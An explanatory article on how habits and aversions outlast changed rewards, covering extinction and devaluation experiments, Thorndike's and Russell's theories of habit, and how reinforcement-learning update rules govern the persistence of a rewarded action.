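# Persistence of learned habits and aversions after rewards change

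## What counts as a habit or aversion outlasting its reward

Animals, people and some machines learn to do more of what is rewarded and less of what is punished. This usually serves them well, but their behaviour does not always change when the rewards do. A rat that has earned food by pressing a lever may keep pressing after the food stops. A dog that got a shock in one corner of a room may avoid that corner long after someone has disconnected the wire. Psychologists have studied both kinds of persistence for more than a century, partly because they resemble human troubles such as addiction and phobia. Computer scientists see something similar in programs that learn by trial and error.

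Although the rat and the dog both look stubborn from outside, a learner might carry on for several quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### Habits, aversions and extinction

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by its consequences. A rat presses a lever more if pressing brings food or switches off a painful noise. In Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an early and influential statement of the idea, the consequence strengthens a bond between a situation and a response.

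Psychologists use "habit" to mean a response that a situation triggers because of past experience, which is narrower than the everyday sense of anything a person does regularly. Laboratory researchers narrow it further. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, contrasts habits with goal-directed actions. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it expects and wants a certain outcome, whereas familiar cues trigger a habit automatically, without the outcome influencing the choice. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, similarly give the standard definition of a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response, formed by long training with reward.

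A rat that badly wants pellets and a rat with a pressing habit can press at the same rate. Researchers usually tell them apart by outcome devaluation, making the reward worthless to the learner after training and then checking whether the trained response continues. In the version that Bouton describes, the experimenter first trains the rat to press a lever for pellets. Then, in a separate stage, the rat eats pellets and receives an injection that makes it sick, until it has an aversion to them. (Letting it eat its fill just before the test is a milder alternative.) A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on different days. Finally, the experimenter gives both groups the lever, delivers no pellets, and counts presses. If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they have combined their knowledge that pressing brings pellets with their knowledge that pellets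 are now disgusting. If they press just as much, they are working for food they would refuse to eat, which is a habit in the strict sense.

The last stage gives no pellets because a rat that tasted one right after pressing could learn during the test that pressing is a bad idea, and the test would no longer show what the rat had learned beforehand. Another weakness of the procedure is that a goal-directed action will look like a habit if the outcome has not really lost its value, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. The learner then keeps responding because it still wants the outcome.

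An aversion is a learned tendency to avoid a situation, object or option after a bad outcome. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* defines avoidance as any response, external or internal, that puts distance between an individual and a threat. A person can therefore avoid a threat without staying physically away, and the paper gives the example of a socially anxious person who attends a gathering but speaks quietly.

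Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the outcome that produced the learning no longer follows. The term also refers to the procedure that causes the decline. The glossary of *The amygdala* covers both uses and applies them to signals as well as actions. An experimenter can stop rewarding a lever press, or keep sounding a tone without the shock that used to follow it. The name is slightly misleading, because some of the learning often remains. One sign of this is savings, which means that the learner acquires the same response faster the second time.

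### The vocabulary for machines

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives as it acts. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Many agents choose using action values, which are estimates of the reward that will follow each action.

The learning rate sets how far one experience moves such an estimate. Suppose an agent values an action at 10, takes it once and gets nothing, with no further reward to come. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards zero, to 9, while a rate of 0.5 moves it halfway, to 5. Differences between update rules also matter a good deal for persistence.

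Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common method in which the agent usually takes the best-looking action but, with some small probability, picks one at random. If that probability is 0.05, the agent picks at random on about one step in twenty. Most of these random picks earn less than the best-looking action would have, but they let the agent discover that a formerly poor option has improved.

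A model-free agent chooses from stored action values or preferences. A model-based agent has learned how its environment works and uses that knowledge to predict the consequences of its actions. Suppose both have learned a route through a maze to a reward, and then both find out, without walking the route, that the reward is gone. The model-based agent can drop the route immediately, but the model-free agent has to walk it again, perhaps many times, before its stored values fall. Model-based choice closely parallels goal-directed action, and model-free choice closely parallels habit. Many researchers rely on this parallel, though a rat may not run either algorithm in its textbook form.

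Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, by adjusting their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a model's network affects the others. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Developers often fine-tune with rewards, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

### Four ways a reward can change

A reward change is any change in the consequences of a behaviour. The reward may stop or reverse, the outcome may lose its value, or a punishment may disappear. The natural way to judge whether a learner has then persisted too long is to compare it with one that makes the best possible use of whatever it has had the chance to find out.

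When a reward stops, this ideal learner quits, or checks occasionally if the reward might resume. How soon it should quit depends on how regular the reward used to be. If every press brought a pellet, a single empty press is strong evidence of a change. If each press had a 50% chance of bringing one, five empty presses in a row would happen by luck about 3% of the time, so by the fifth the learner has decent reason to suspect a change. If the chance was only one in ten, the probability of an unbroken run of empty presses doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th. A long stretch of unrewarded pressing is therefore not by itself a sign that something is wrong with the learner.

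*Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning* describes the standard reversal, in which two signals each predict a different outcome and then the outcomes are swapped. The equivalent for actions uses two levers, only one of which delivers food, and then switches which one does. The ideal learner stops pressing the old lever and also learns to press the one that now delivers food. Molinero and colleagues describe a harsher arrangement, in which responding prevents a reward from arriving. The ideal learner then stops responding, because continuing to press wastes effort and loses food.

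Devaluation makes the pellets less valuable to the animal, but pressing the lever still delivers them. An ideal learner should stop pressing without any further experience with the lever once it knows that pressing produces pellets and has found the pellets disgusting.

The removal of a punishment is the hardest of these cases to judge. A learner usually can't tell from a distance that a danger has gone, so they have to go and look or find out some other way. Whether they should look depends on the stakes. Someone who met a vicious dog on a short cut that saves one minute might sensibly never use it again, even if the dog died the following week. If the short cut saves an hour a day, the time saved soon makes a cautious look worthwhile. A learner can therefore act on a false belief about a danger for life and still be behaving reasonably.

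Some apparent cases involve no change in reward. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a street, which ideally should persist when no traffic comes. The danger was always occasional, so one would expect an empty road most of the time.

### Why the behaviour continues

Sometimes the learner has stopped learning, as is normal for a language model in use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that developers usually build agents on models whose weights are fixed at deployment and rarely or never change afterwards. Praising a chatbot's answer doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. Further training comes in batches, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the gap between a provider's updates at weeks to months.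 A change in reward cannot affect the weights between updates.

Some models are still updated after deployment. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described retraining its Composer model on users' interactions and producing a new version every five hours. It has also described releasing new versions of Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, throughout the day, a practice it called unusual. An instruction in the conversation can also change what a model does, even if its weights stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues attach an external memory, where the agent stores written lessons from its successes and failures and searches them during later tasks. It is therefore worth checking which parts of a deployed system, including its weights, instructions and memory, could reflect the change in reward.

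In other cases the learner could still learn but never meets the new conditions. The dog that stays out of the corner, for example, gets no shock, just as when the wire was live, so its avoidance still appears to work. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, a review of animal and clinical research, notes that animals that keep avoiding during extinction training get fewer opportunities to learn that the warning signal has become harmless. The same can happen with rewards. A diner who always orders the one good dish will not find out that the rest of the menu has improved. For a language model, the equivalent is fine-tuning on examples that never include the situation in which the old behaviour appears.

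A learner may also encounter and register the new conditions but revise its behaviour slowly. Its learning rate may be low, or the old reward may have been so erratic that evidence of the change takes time to build up. The behaviour still declines, but with a delay.

One can often tell these cases apart by intervening. For example, one can lead the dog into the corner, now safe, and keep it there for a while. If the fear fades within a few visits, lack of contact had probably kept it going. If the fear takes fifty visits to fade, the dog was also slow to revise its fear. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory will behave the same way in its thousandth conversation as in its first, whatever its users do.

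Devaluation fits this scheme awkwardly. A rat that has been sick after eating pellets has the relevant information, but it has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it finds disgusting. The devaluation test relies on this gap. A rat that chooses by working out consequences already has all the information it needs, whereas one that chooses from a stored tendency to press has not yet had the one experience that would weaken that tendency.

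In another case, the behaviour stops, which looks like successful change, but later returns. *The computational nature of memory modification* distinguishes three ways this happens. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after time passes, with no other trigger needed. In reinstatement, it returns after the learner encounters the original outcome by itself. For example, a shock with no warning tone can revive the response to the tone. In renewal, the response returns because the surroundings differ from those in which it was extinguished. For example, a person who lost a fear of spiders in a therapist's office might feel it again in a cellar.

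These returns are a serious problem for any theory that extinction is unlearning. Simple models of conditioning predict that extinction wipes out the original association, and researchers now widely accept that this prediction is wrong. The prevailing view is that extinction adds a second memory, roughly "not here, not now", which competes with the first. *Neural correlates of appetitive extinction learning* says only that extinction does not "largely" erase the original memory, which leaves room for some loss.

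### Three ways to measure persistence

The most direct measure is how long the behaviour lasts after the reward change. Responding rarely ends at a clean point, so experimenters set a stopping criterion in advance. In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) required a pigeon to refrain from pecking the formerly rewarded picture on at least 17 of the last 20 trials, whether it pecked the other picture or nothing. A looser criterion would give a shorter duration for the same bird. Duration is most useful for comparing similar learners under different conditions, because measures such as a rat's lever presses and a language model's training steps have no common unit. After devaluation, experimenters usually compare the rate of responding with a control group's, because they want to know whether the response drops at all before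 the learner has any new experience with it.

Measuring whether the behaviour returns requires a second test. Once responding has met the criterion, the experimenter waits, presents the outcome alone, or changes the surroundings, then counts responses again. The classic renewal design is called ABA: training in setting A, extinction in setting B, then a test back in A. The reward must stay off during the test, otherwise the learner may be learning the response anew. The strength of a negative result depends on the range of settings tested, which matters considerably for language models because people use them in far more situations than any tester can cover.

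The remaining measure is how fast the learner relearns the response. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, lay out the standard three-part test for savings: learn the response, unlearn it until no outward trace remains, then relearn it under the original conditions. If learning took 100 trials and relearning takes 40, the savings are 60%. This test can reveal traces of the original learning that other measures miss, because it does not depend on the old behaviour reappearing unprompted. But a rat also knows the box, the lever and the routine better the second time, and that alone could speed up relearning. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a comparison animal with the same general practice but no history of reward for that particular response.

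## What Thorndike's law of effect and Russell's account of habit say about change

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with food outside. The door of each box opened if the cat did one specific thing, such as pulling a loop or turning a button. A cat new to a box clawed, bit and squeezed at everything in reach until it tripped the mechanism by accident. Over repeated trials, the cat gradually stopped making the useless movements. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape from one box on its first attempt and 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth.

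Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) reprinted these experiments and added a chapter that reduced all learning to two laws. Ten years later, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell adopted both laws in his account of habit and desire. Both men wrote mainly about how animals acquire habits and much less about how animals lose them. Their definitions give some odd results for an animal whose reward has stopped.

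### The two laws

Under Thorndike's law of effect, a response that brings an animal satisfaction becomes more firmly connected to the situation in which the animal made it, so the animal is more likely to respond the same way next time. Discomfort weakens the connection. More satisfaction or discomfort makes a bigger change. Under his law of exercise, the connection grows stronger in proportion to how often the animal has made the response in that situation, and to how vigorous and prolonged the responses were. Both laws hold only when other things are equal.

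Thorndike defined satisfaction and discomfort by what animals do. An animal does nothing to avoid a satisfying state of affairs and often works to attain or keep it, but it commonly avoids or abandons a discomforting one. He added that the consequence must come quickly. If a door opened one second after a cat turned a button, he expected the cat to learn fast, but with a delay of 500 seconds it would almost certainly never learn. He also held that a response that brings little or no satisfaction can become more firmly connected to a situation than a more satisfying one if the animal makes it often enough.

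Hearst (1999) stresses in *After the Puzzle Boxes* that Thorndike did not think the satisfaction became part of what the animal learned. This is the most important part of the theory for persistence. In his theory, the cat acquires a connection between the inside of the box and pulling the loop. It doesn't learn that the loop leads to fish or come to expect fish. So if the cat later comes to loathe fish, its tendency to pull the loop should stay the same until it next pulls the loop and gets a result it dislikes. Devaluation experiments test this implication.

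### When the satisfaction stops

Suppose a lever that used to deliver pellets now delivers nothing, so pressing it brings the rat neither satisfaction nor discomfort. On a literal reading, the law of effect then leaves the habit unchanged, since only discomfort weakens a connection. But under the law of exercise, each unrewarded press strengthens the connection slightly, so the rat should keep pressing forever. Rats eventually stop, so either the laws are incomplete or Thorndike counted a missing reward as a discomfort.

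Thorndike probably thought that a lack of reward was enough to weaken a habit, at least for hungry animals in boxes. In his original account of the cats, he wrote that success stamps a connection in and that it gets "stamped out" when no pleasure results. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of him similarly attributes the stamping out to an "unsatisfactory" outcome. In the 1911 chapter, a connection weakens only when discomfort follows, but Thorndike lists starvation and capture among the causes of discomfort. A hungry cat that claws at the wrong spot stays hungry and shut in, so discomfort follows every failure and the two wordings agree. They differ for an animal that is already comfortable. A man who flips a dead light switch as he walks into a sunlit room feels no discomfort, so under the 1911 wording he should keep flipping it, a little more reliably each time.

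Thorndike had a good argument that repetition alone can't get rid of failures. Another psychologist, Stevenson Smith, had proposed that practice alone could explain learning, because the successful response occurs on every trial and any given failure only on some. Thorndike considered an animal with three possible responses, only one of which opens the door. If the animal tries them in random order without repeating any, the successful response occurs once per trial and each of the others on half the trials, so it practises the right response twice as much as either wrong one. But animals commonly repeat a failed response many times before trying another. If this animal makes each wrong response six times before moving on, each failure occurs three times per trial on average and the success still only once. Practice would then favour the failures, and eventually the animal would never get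 out.

After a reward stops, a rat with a long history of pressing a lever will still press far more than it does anything else, so practice keeps strengthening the habit. The habit can weaken only if something counteracts practice. If the discomfort of staying hungry does this, the result depends on which effect is larger. Thorndike made the strength of a habit proportional to the number of repetitions, so each press should add about the same amount. If each unrewarded press also subtracts a fixed amount, the rat either starts to give up at once or never does. If it does give up, a longer history of reward means that the habit is stronger to begin with and takes longer to disappear. Thorndike gave no figures to show which effect is larger.

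Student guides often include a law of disuse. Simply Psychology's *Edward Thorndike*, for instance, divides the law of exercise into two parts: using a connection strengthens it, and not using it weakens it. Thorndike's chapter on the laws mentions disuse a few times in passing, alongside use, but his statement of the law includes only the strengthening part. Disuse wouldn't weaken the lever habit anyway, because a rat that keeps pressing is using the connection. If a dog avoids a corner where it once got a shock, disuse might even make the avoidance harder to undo, because the dog's old tendency to walk into that corner should fade further the longer the dog stays away.

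Responses also compete with each other. If pushing a panel now brings the rat food, satisfaction strengthens panel-pushing until it is stronger than lever-pressing. The rat then stops pressing even though nothing has weakened the old connection. This fits the fact that extinguished responses often return and that animals relearn them quickly. It fits less well with rats that stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers food in a bare box where no other action is rewarded, unless grooming and resting count as small satisfactions.

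### Thorndike's second thoughts

Around 1930 Thorndike returned to research on learning, and his new experiments led him to admit, "I was wrong" (quoted in Hearst). He had come to doubt the law of exercise and the half of the law of effect that deals with discomfort.

Thorndike's doubts about repetition came from studies such as one in which blindfolded people tried to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without hearing how long the lines were. If practice alone strengthened responses, the lengths that people drew most often at the start should have become more common, but they did not. People did improve when he told them the length of each line.

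Thorndike's doubts about punishment came partly from experiments with chicks. A chick could choose among three alleys. One led to a minute in a large compartment with other chicks and grain on the floor, and the other two led to 30 seconds shut in a small space. The reward made chicks more likely to choose the same alley again, but the confinement seemed to have little or no effect. Similarly, people answering long lists of words tended to repeat an answer after hearing "right", but hearing "wrong" did not seem to make them less likely to repeat one. Thorndike withdrew the second half of the law of effect and declared that punishment weakened a response far less than reward strengthened one.

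The evidence does not really support so strong a conclusion. The chicks' punishment, half a minute alone in a small space, was mild compared with the reward of food, freedom and company. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the chick trials, recalled that chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley straight after a punishment. Thorndike left those trials out of the count, which would have hidden some of the effect he was looking for. In the word experiments, "right" gave more information than "wrong". If there are ten possible answers, "right" identifies the correct one, while "wrong" leaves nine possibilities. B. F. Skinner, a later and very influential student of reward, at first reached a similar view of punishment, then accepted that it could be quite effective if severe enough.

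In Thorndike's revised theory, an unrewarded press no longer does much to strengthen the connection, which is an improvement on the original, but nothing does much to weaken it either. The rat should therefore keep pressing at roughly its old rate until another response is better rewarded, which is a stranger prediction than the original theory's. It also implies that the only reliable way to break a bad habit is to reward a competing response. Thorndike did allow that punishment might help indirectly, by making behaviour more variable and so giving a better response the chance to be rewarded. A missing reward could presumably do the same.

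Thorndike also reported that people tended to repeat wrong answers that stood close to a rewarded answer in the list. According to Hearst, later results support this only for answers that come immediately after the rewarded one. Even with this limit, a reward for one response can strengthen another, which is one more way a useless response can persist.

### Cat 10 and the chicks

Thorndike's early records are more informative about persistence than his laws are. Thorndike taught several cats to climb the front of their cage when he said "I must feed those cats!", after which he fed them. They weren't listening closely. One cat climbed just as eagerly to "My name is Thorndike". With cat 10 he began to mix in a second sentence, "I will not feed them", and when he said that he gave no food. The cat at first often climbed at both sentences. It needed about 350 trials with the no-food sentence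 before it reliably stayed down. (Thorndike gives 380 in another passage.)

When the cat climbed in response to the wrong sentence, Thorndike gave it no food but did not punish it. The lack of food was enough to eliminate the response, although this took a very long time. The 1911 wording of the law of effect can still cover this result if going without food counts as a discomfort for a hungry cat.

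Eighty days later, Thorndike tested cat 10 again, with 50 no-food trials scattered among 25 food trials. The cat climbed every time it heard the food sentence. It also climbed on 12 of the first 17 no-food trials, then less and less often, and only once in the last 15. Thorndike judged that these 50 trials had brought the cat to the point it had taken 350 trials to reach the first time, about 86% fewer.

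After eighty days, Cat 10 still knew when to climb but had partly forgotten when not to. The tendency to climb had outlasted the training that restrained it, much as in spontaneous recovery. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one cat, with no comparison animal to show how much general practice helped. Cat 10 had also never earned food by climbing at the no-food sentence, since its response to that sentence had spread from the food sentence.

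Thorndike used the same record to argue that cats have no real memory. He reasoned that once the cat remembered that the second sentence meant no fish, it would have stopped climbing immediately and for good. Instead, its wrong responses declined gradually. But a cat that remembered dimly, or couldn't always tell the two sentences apart, would have shown the same gradual decline.

Most of Thorndike's evidence on what he called the permanence of associations comes from retesting animals after a gap, with the reward unchanged. One cat that had learned to escape by turning a button took 3, 9 and 8 seconds to get out after fourteen days, but another could not get out of the button box within ten minutes after twenty days. After ten days away, chicks repeated a maze that required 23 separate associations. Retention matters because a habit that fades within a week can't outlast its reward by much.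 But the old response still worked in these tests, and good retention does not show that an animal will keep responding once the response begins to fail.

In the screen experiment, Thorndike changed the conditions after chicks had learned a habit. He put a chick on a box 34 inches high, from which it could see food and other chicks in the pen below. Wire screens stopped it from jumping straight down, so it had to hop to a second box 25 inches high, then to a third 16 inches high, and from there into the pen. After 75 or 80 trials, he took the screens away. The chick went to the edge, looked over, walked up and down for a while, and then took the long way round as before. One chick went to the edge nine times and jumped after seven minutes. Thorndike concluded that habit had inhibited the instinct to jump.

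The long way still led to the food, so these chicks lost only a little time and had much less reason to change than a rat whose lever no longer delivers food. The height of the box could also explain their hesitation. In separate tests on chicks about four days old, Thorndike found that six out of eight would jump from 27½ inches within five minutes, and that they would not jump from 39. The height of the top box was between those two. A chick with no experience of screens might also have hesitated at the edge and then taken the steps, but Thorndike describes no such chick for comparison. He does report the same hesitation on the 25-inch box, which is harder to explain by height.

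Cats that had learned to escape by pulling a loop kept pulling it after Thorndike opened a hole in the top of the box, although a cat that happened to notice the hole might use it. The cats that kept pulling the loop did not know about the hole, whereas the chicks had looked straight at the shorter route and still not taken it.

Thorndike comes closest to discussing a reward that fails to appear when he describes cats he trained by opening the door whenever they licked themselves. Sometimes he kept the door shut after a lick. The cat then did not lick again at once, whereas a cat that had pressed a thumb latch without success would press it again straight away. He admitted he didn't know why. His laws don't obviously explain the difference, apart from his suggestion that some responses connect with a situation more readily than others.

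### What Russell meant by a habit

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell treated habit largely as a matter of expectation. A horse that has often been driven along one road resists being driven another way. Domestic animals expect food when they see the person who feeds them, but the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck. Russell used these examples to discuss induction, the inference from past cases to future ones, and argued that repetition produces an expectation whether or not there are good grounds for it.

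Russell's chicken is a poor example of persistence because the farmer kills it before it can learn from the change. Running up to him was reasonable given what it had seen. The horse is a better example because it can learn from the new road, but Russell doesn't say how long it resists or whether the old road led to food.

In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell (1921) defined habit without referring to expectation. A movement embodies a habit if it is due to previous experience of similar situations and the animal would have moved differently without that experience. This definition is much broader than the strict laboratory one, because it covers both a rat that presses a lever for pellets it wants and a rat that presses for pellets it would refuse to eat.

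Russell, following the German biologist Richard Semon, classed habits among "mnemic phenomena". These are responses that, as far as anyone has observed, can't be explained by the present stimulus and the organism's present state alone. A burnt child fears the fire even if the burn has left no visible mark, so the explanation has to include the past burn. Russell wrote the general form as "A, B, C,... in the past, together with X now, cause Y now."

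Russell then condensed all these cases into a single law. If a complex stimulus has caused a complex reaction, part of that stimulus will tend to bring back the whole reaction on a later occasion. The law has no term for consequences. A hundred lever presses that brought pellets and a hundred that brought nothing count the same, because in each case the box and the lever led to a press. Russell conceded that the law needed some account of the influence of frequency, "and so on", but most of what matters for persistence would have to come from the part he left unspecified. The general form can include unrewarded presses among the past events A, B and C, but it does not specify what difference they should make.

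Russell also considered how past experience keeps its influence while the animal isn't responding. Semon proposed that experience leaves a physical trace in the body, which he called an engram. Russell leaned toward this view but left open a stranger possibility, that the past event directly helps cause the later response, with no trace in between. If so, unlearning in the literal sense would be impossible, because a trace in the brain might wear away but a past event can't be removed. A later failure would only be a further cause alongside the earlier successes.

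### Discomfort as a push

Russell accepted Thorndike's laws provided he could explain satisfaction and discomfort in his own way. He thought desire was at bottom a push away from the present state, not, as we usually think, an attraction towards something we imagine, such as dinner. On his account, a sensation is uncomfortable if it causes movements that tend to end it, and pleasant if it causes no movement or only movements that tend to prolong it. A hungry animal therefore stays restless until it eats, then settles down. Russell called such a sequence a behaviour-cycle and the result that ends it the purpose of the cycle.

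Russell's definition of discomfort seems to fit the law of effect. Hunger causes movements that tend to end it, so it is a discomfort by definition. A rat that presses an empty lever is still hungry afterwards, so discomfort follows the press and weakens the connection. This explanation doesn't require the rat to feel disappointed.

Russell's revision changes less than it seems to, because Thorndike's definitions were already about behaviour, as Russell acknowledged in a footnote, and Thorndike had listed starvation as a discomfort. The revision also works only for an animal that wants something. A rat that has eaten its fill and presses a lever out of habit isn't hungry afterwards, so nothing weakens the connection, and under the law of exercise the habit grows stronger. On this account, removing the reward would not weaken habits in the strict sense.

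Hunger also follows nearly everything that an unfed rat does. Sniffing, turning round and walking to the lever all leave it as hungry as before, so all of them should weaken, and pressing would weaken faster than the rest mainly because the rat does more of it. A single pellet doesn't end a rat's hunger either. Russell allowed that an appreciable drop in discomfort counts as pleasure, but small rewards don't always calm an animal. Russell (1927), in *Philosophy*, published in Britain as *An Outline of Philosophy*, quotes the American psychologist John B. Watson on rats that got one bite of food at the end of a maze before their next run. The taste made them almost frantic, but their average time fell from over seventeen minutes to a little over seven. If the frenzy is an attempt to prolong the pleasure of eating, it becomes hard to tell pleasure from discomfort by watching the animal.

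In Russell's account, discomfort keeps the animal moving until it gets the result or something interrupts it. A hungry rat has learned to press when hungry in this box, so the discomfort that is supposed to weaken the press also triggers it. Each failure should weaken the connection more in a hungrier rat, because its discomfort is greater. But a hungrier rat should also press more vigorously, and under the law of exercise vigour strengthens the connection. Neither Thorndike nor Russell specified how these effects balance.

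Russell's definition is more useful for aversions. If the sight of a fireplace frightens the burnt child and backing away ends the fear, then the fear is a discomfort, its end is a pleasure, and each retreat strengthens the habit of retreating. Thorndike also counted relief from pain as a satisfaction. Even if the fire has been out for years, backing away still brings relief, so the habit continues to be rewarded.

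Russell also described people who persist in something unrewarding because they have mistaken what they want. A man whose lover has jilted him wants revenge, but he thinks himself too civilised for that and concludes that he wants to travel round the world. He finds the East disappointing and stays restless until he hears that she has been jilted too, when he suddenly finds the tropical islands delightful. His travels never satisfied him in the first place, though from outside they might look like a stubborn habit. Understanding himself better may help him more than further disappointing travel would.

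### Desire defined by repetition

By 1927 Russell was worried that nobody can observe an animal's satisfaction, so he turned the law of effect into a definition. According to Russell, when we say that an animal desires a situation, we mean that it tends to repeat acts that have led to that situation. For example, a rat desires cheese if it tends to take a path again after once reaching cheese that way.

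If "satisfying" just means "such that the animal repeats what led to it", the law of effect cannot be false, because animals repeat what satisfies them by definition. Meehl (1950) quotes the psychologist Ernest Hilgard, who pointed out that Thorndike avoided this problem by identifying satisfying and annoying states independently of their influence on learning. For example, one can first watch whether a cat seeks out fish and holds on to it, then test whether fish strengthens loop-pulling.

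Russell's definition also doesn't distinguish habit from desire. A rat that presses for pellets it would refuse to eat is repeating an act that has led to pellets, so by this definition it desires them. In his summary of the two laws, Russell wrote that animals tend to repeat both what has brought them pleasure and what they have often done before. If frequency alone can make an animal repeat an act, the repetition doesn't prove that the animal desires the result.

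Russell's account gives even stranger results after the reward stops. While the rat keeps pressing the lever, it repeats an act that now leads to an empty tray, so the account seems to imply that it desires empty trays. Once the rat stops pressing, the account seems to imply that it doesn't desire pellets, though it would eat one if offered. Russell could reply that he meant a general tendency across many situations and acts. That would help, but then pressing a particular lever would be only weak evidence of what the rat wants.

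Russell's 1921 definition of purpose was better suited to the problem. It defined the purpose of a series of actions as whatever brings the series to an end, so one can test whether a rat is pressing a lever for food by feeding it and seeing whether it stops. A rat that keeps pressing after a full meal is not acting on a desire for food, even if it learned to press for food.

### Watson and the child at the radiator

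Watson, a founder of behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour, thought even the law of effect was unnecessary. In the earlier book, Russell discussed a theory of Watson's that resembles Smith's, in which the successful movement is learned because it occurs on every trial, while each of the others occurs on only about half. Russell objected that on this theory no improvement should appear until after the second trial, but animals already do better on the second. Watson's own rats did, and so did cat 12, which took 160 seconds on its first attempt and 30 on its second.

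By the later book, Watson had settled on conditioning as the source of all habits. When one stimulus shortly precedes another that already produces a reaction, the first will come to produce that reaction by itself. If a person repeatedly hears a bell while facing a bright light, their pupils will eventually contract at the bell alone. Russell quotes Watson as writing that the new stimulus becomes "ever thereafter" a substitute for the old one. Taken literally, this rules out extinction, since the bell should keep contracting the pupils for life even if the light never accompanies it again.

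Russell objected to the principle's scope, not to the phrase "ever thereafter". He thought it covers too much, since the word "pepper" doesn't make people sneeze however often the two have occurred together. He also thought, less confidently, that it covers too little. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had watched a chimpanzee called Sultan fail to reach a banana with either of two short bamboo sticks, then fit one into the other and use the longer stick without hesitation. Russell doubted that conditioning could explain such sudden solutions and thought the behaviourists had yet to prove their case.

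Russell retells Watson's example of a child who touched a hot radiator once and then avoided it for two years. Watson argued that a habit formed in a single trial leaves no room for the gradual stamping in and stamping out that Thorndike described. This doesn't follow, because Thorndike's law allows a large discomfort to make a large change, and Thorndike had reported that cats in two of his boxes learned the response almost completely from a single success.

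The child's two years of avoiding the radiator after a single touch could reflect either caution or a habit that has outlived its reason. The radiator may have been hot for much of that time, in which case the child was sensible to keep away. If it was cold, a child who never touched it had no way to find out, so one bad experience could have been enough to sustain the aversion. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how often the child came near the radiator when it was cold, and what happened if someone put the child's hand on it.

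### A missing account of extinction

Russell gives no theory of extinction. His law of mnemic phenomena explains why a past experience still has effects, and his account of desire explains why a hungry animal keeps moving, but neither includes a process by which failure weakens a learned habit. Thorndike thought the strength of a connection could fall as well as rise, though he was unsure what lowered it.

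Russell knew that experience can correct a response. In his 1921 book, he repeats Semon's observation that hunters can lure a stag by imitating the calls of other deer, but the older the stag, the better the imitation has to be. He presents this as an example of an instinct improving with experience. He doesn't ask how the correction works, or whether a stag that has escaped hunters for some years becomes easy to fool again.

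Russell comes closest to discussing a stopped reward when he writes about Köhler's apes. He says that a hungry monkey near a banana first does what has got it bananas before. If that fails, and the monkey has gone long enough without food, is in good health and isn't too tired, it tries things that have never got it a banana. This is a plausible description of an animal abandoning an old method, but Russell doesn't explain how many failures that takes, whether the old method loses strength, or whether the monkey would go straight back to it the next morning.

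## How reinforcement learning algorithms revise a rewarded habit

Programming a reinforcement learning agent requires an exact rule for how it adjusts after each reward. The programmer therefore has to specify how much a single unrewarded lever press weakens a habit, which Thorndike never worked out. With that rule, we can calculate how long a habit will outlast its reward. Depending on the rule, an agent might stop pressing the lever after a dozen unrewarded presses, after ten thousand, or never.

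### Estimating what an action is worth

Suppose an agent keeps an estimate, V, of the reward it gets for pressing a lever. After each press it receives a reward r and updates the estimate:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate, and r − V is the prediction error, the reward the agent got minus the reward it expected. When the lever stops producing rewards, r is 0, so each press multiplies V by 1 − α. After n unrewarded presses, V is (1 − α)^n times its starting value.

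Suppose the lever used to give a reward of 1 but now gives nothing, while a second lever gives 0.3. The agent's estimate V for the first lever starts at 1, its estimate for the second is 0.3, and it always presses the lever with the higher estimate. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, V is 0.314 after eleven unrewarded presses and 0.282 after twelve, so the agent then switches levers.

The length of training hardly matters here unless it is very short. Starting from V = 0, fifty rewarded presses raise V to 0.995 and 5,000 raise it to almost exactly 1, but in both cases the agent stops after twelve unrewarded presses. After only ten rewarded presses, V is 0.65 and the agent stops after eight.

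An agent that takes a plain average of all its past rewards is slower to revise a habit the longer that habit was rewarded, because each new result counts for less as the record grows. After 100 rewarded presses and n unrewarded ones, the average is 100/(100 + n), which first falls below 0.3 when n is 234. After 1,000 rewarded presses, it takes 2,334 unrewarded ones. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) gives the general rule that the error shrinks to 1/(k + 1) of its original size only after k times as many further steps as the agent had already taken. A plain average is therefore a sensible choice only if rewards never change.

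The running estimate V handles erratic rewards poorly. If the lever used to give a reward of 1 on a random half of presses, V stays near 0.5 and then falls below 0.3 after about five unrewarded presses instead of twelve. An ideal learner would press for longer when rewards had been irregular, but V is only an average and doesn't record how irregular they were.

The same rule predicts no savings. The agent stores nothing about the lever except V, so once extinction has brought V back to 0, the agent relearns at the same speed as one that has never pressed. This assumes that V reaches 0. In the example with two levers, the agent quits while V is still 0.28. If the first lever starts giving rewards again and the agent tries it once, V rises to 0.35 and the habit returns, whereas a new agent needs four rewarded presses to get above 0.3. An experimenter who declared the habit extinct as soon as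 the agent stopped pressing would therefore record savings.

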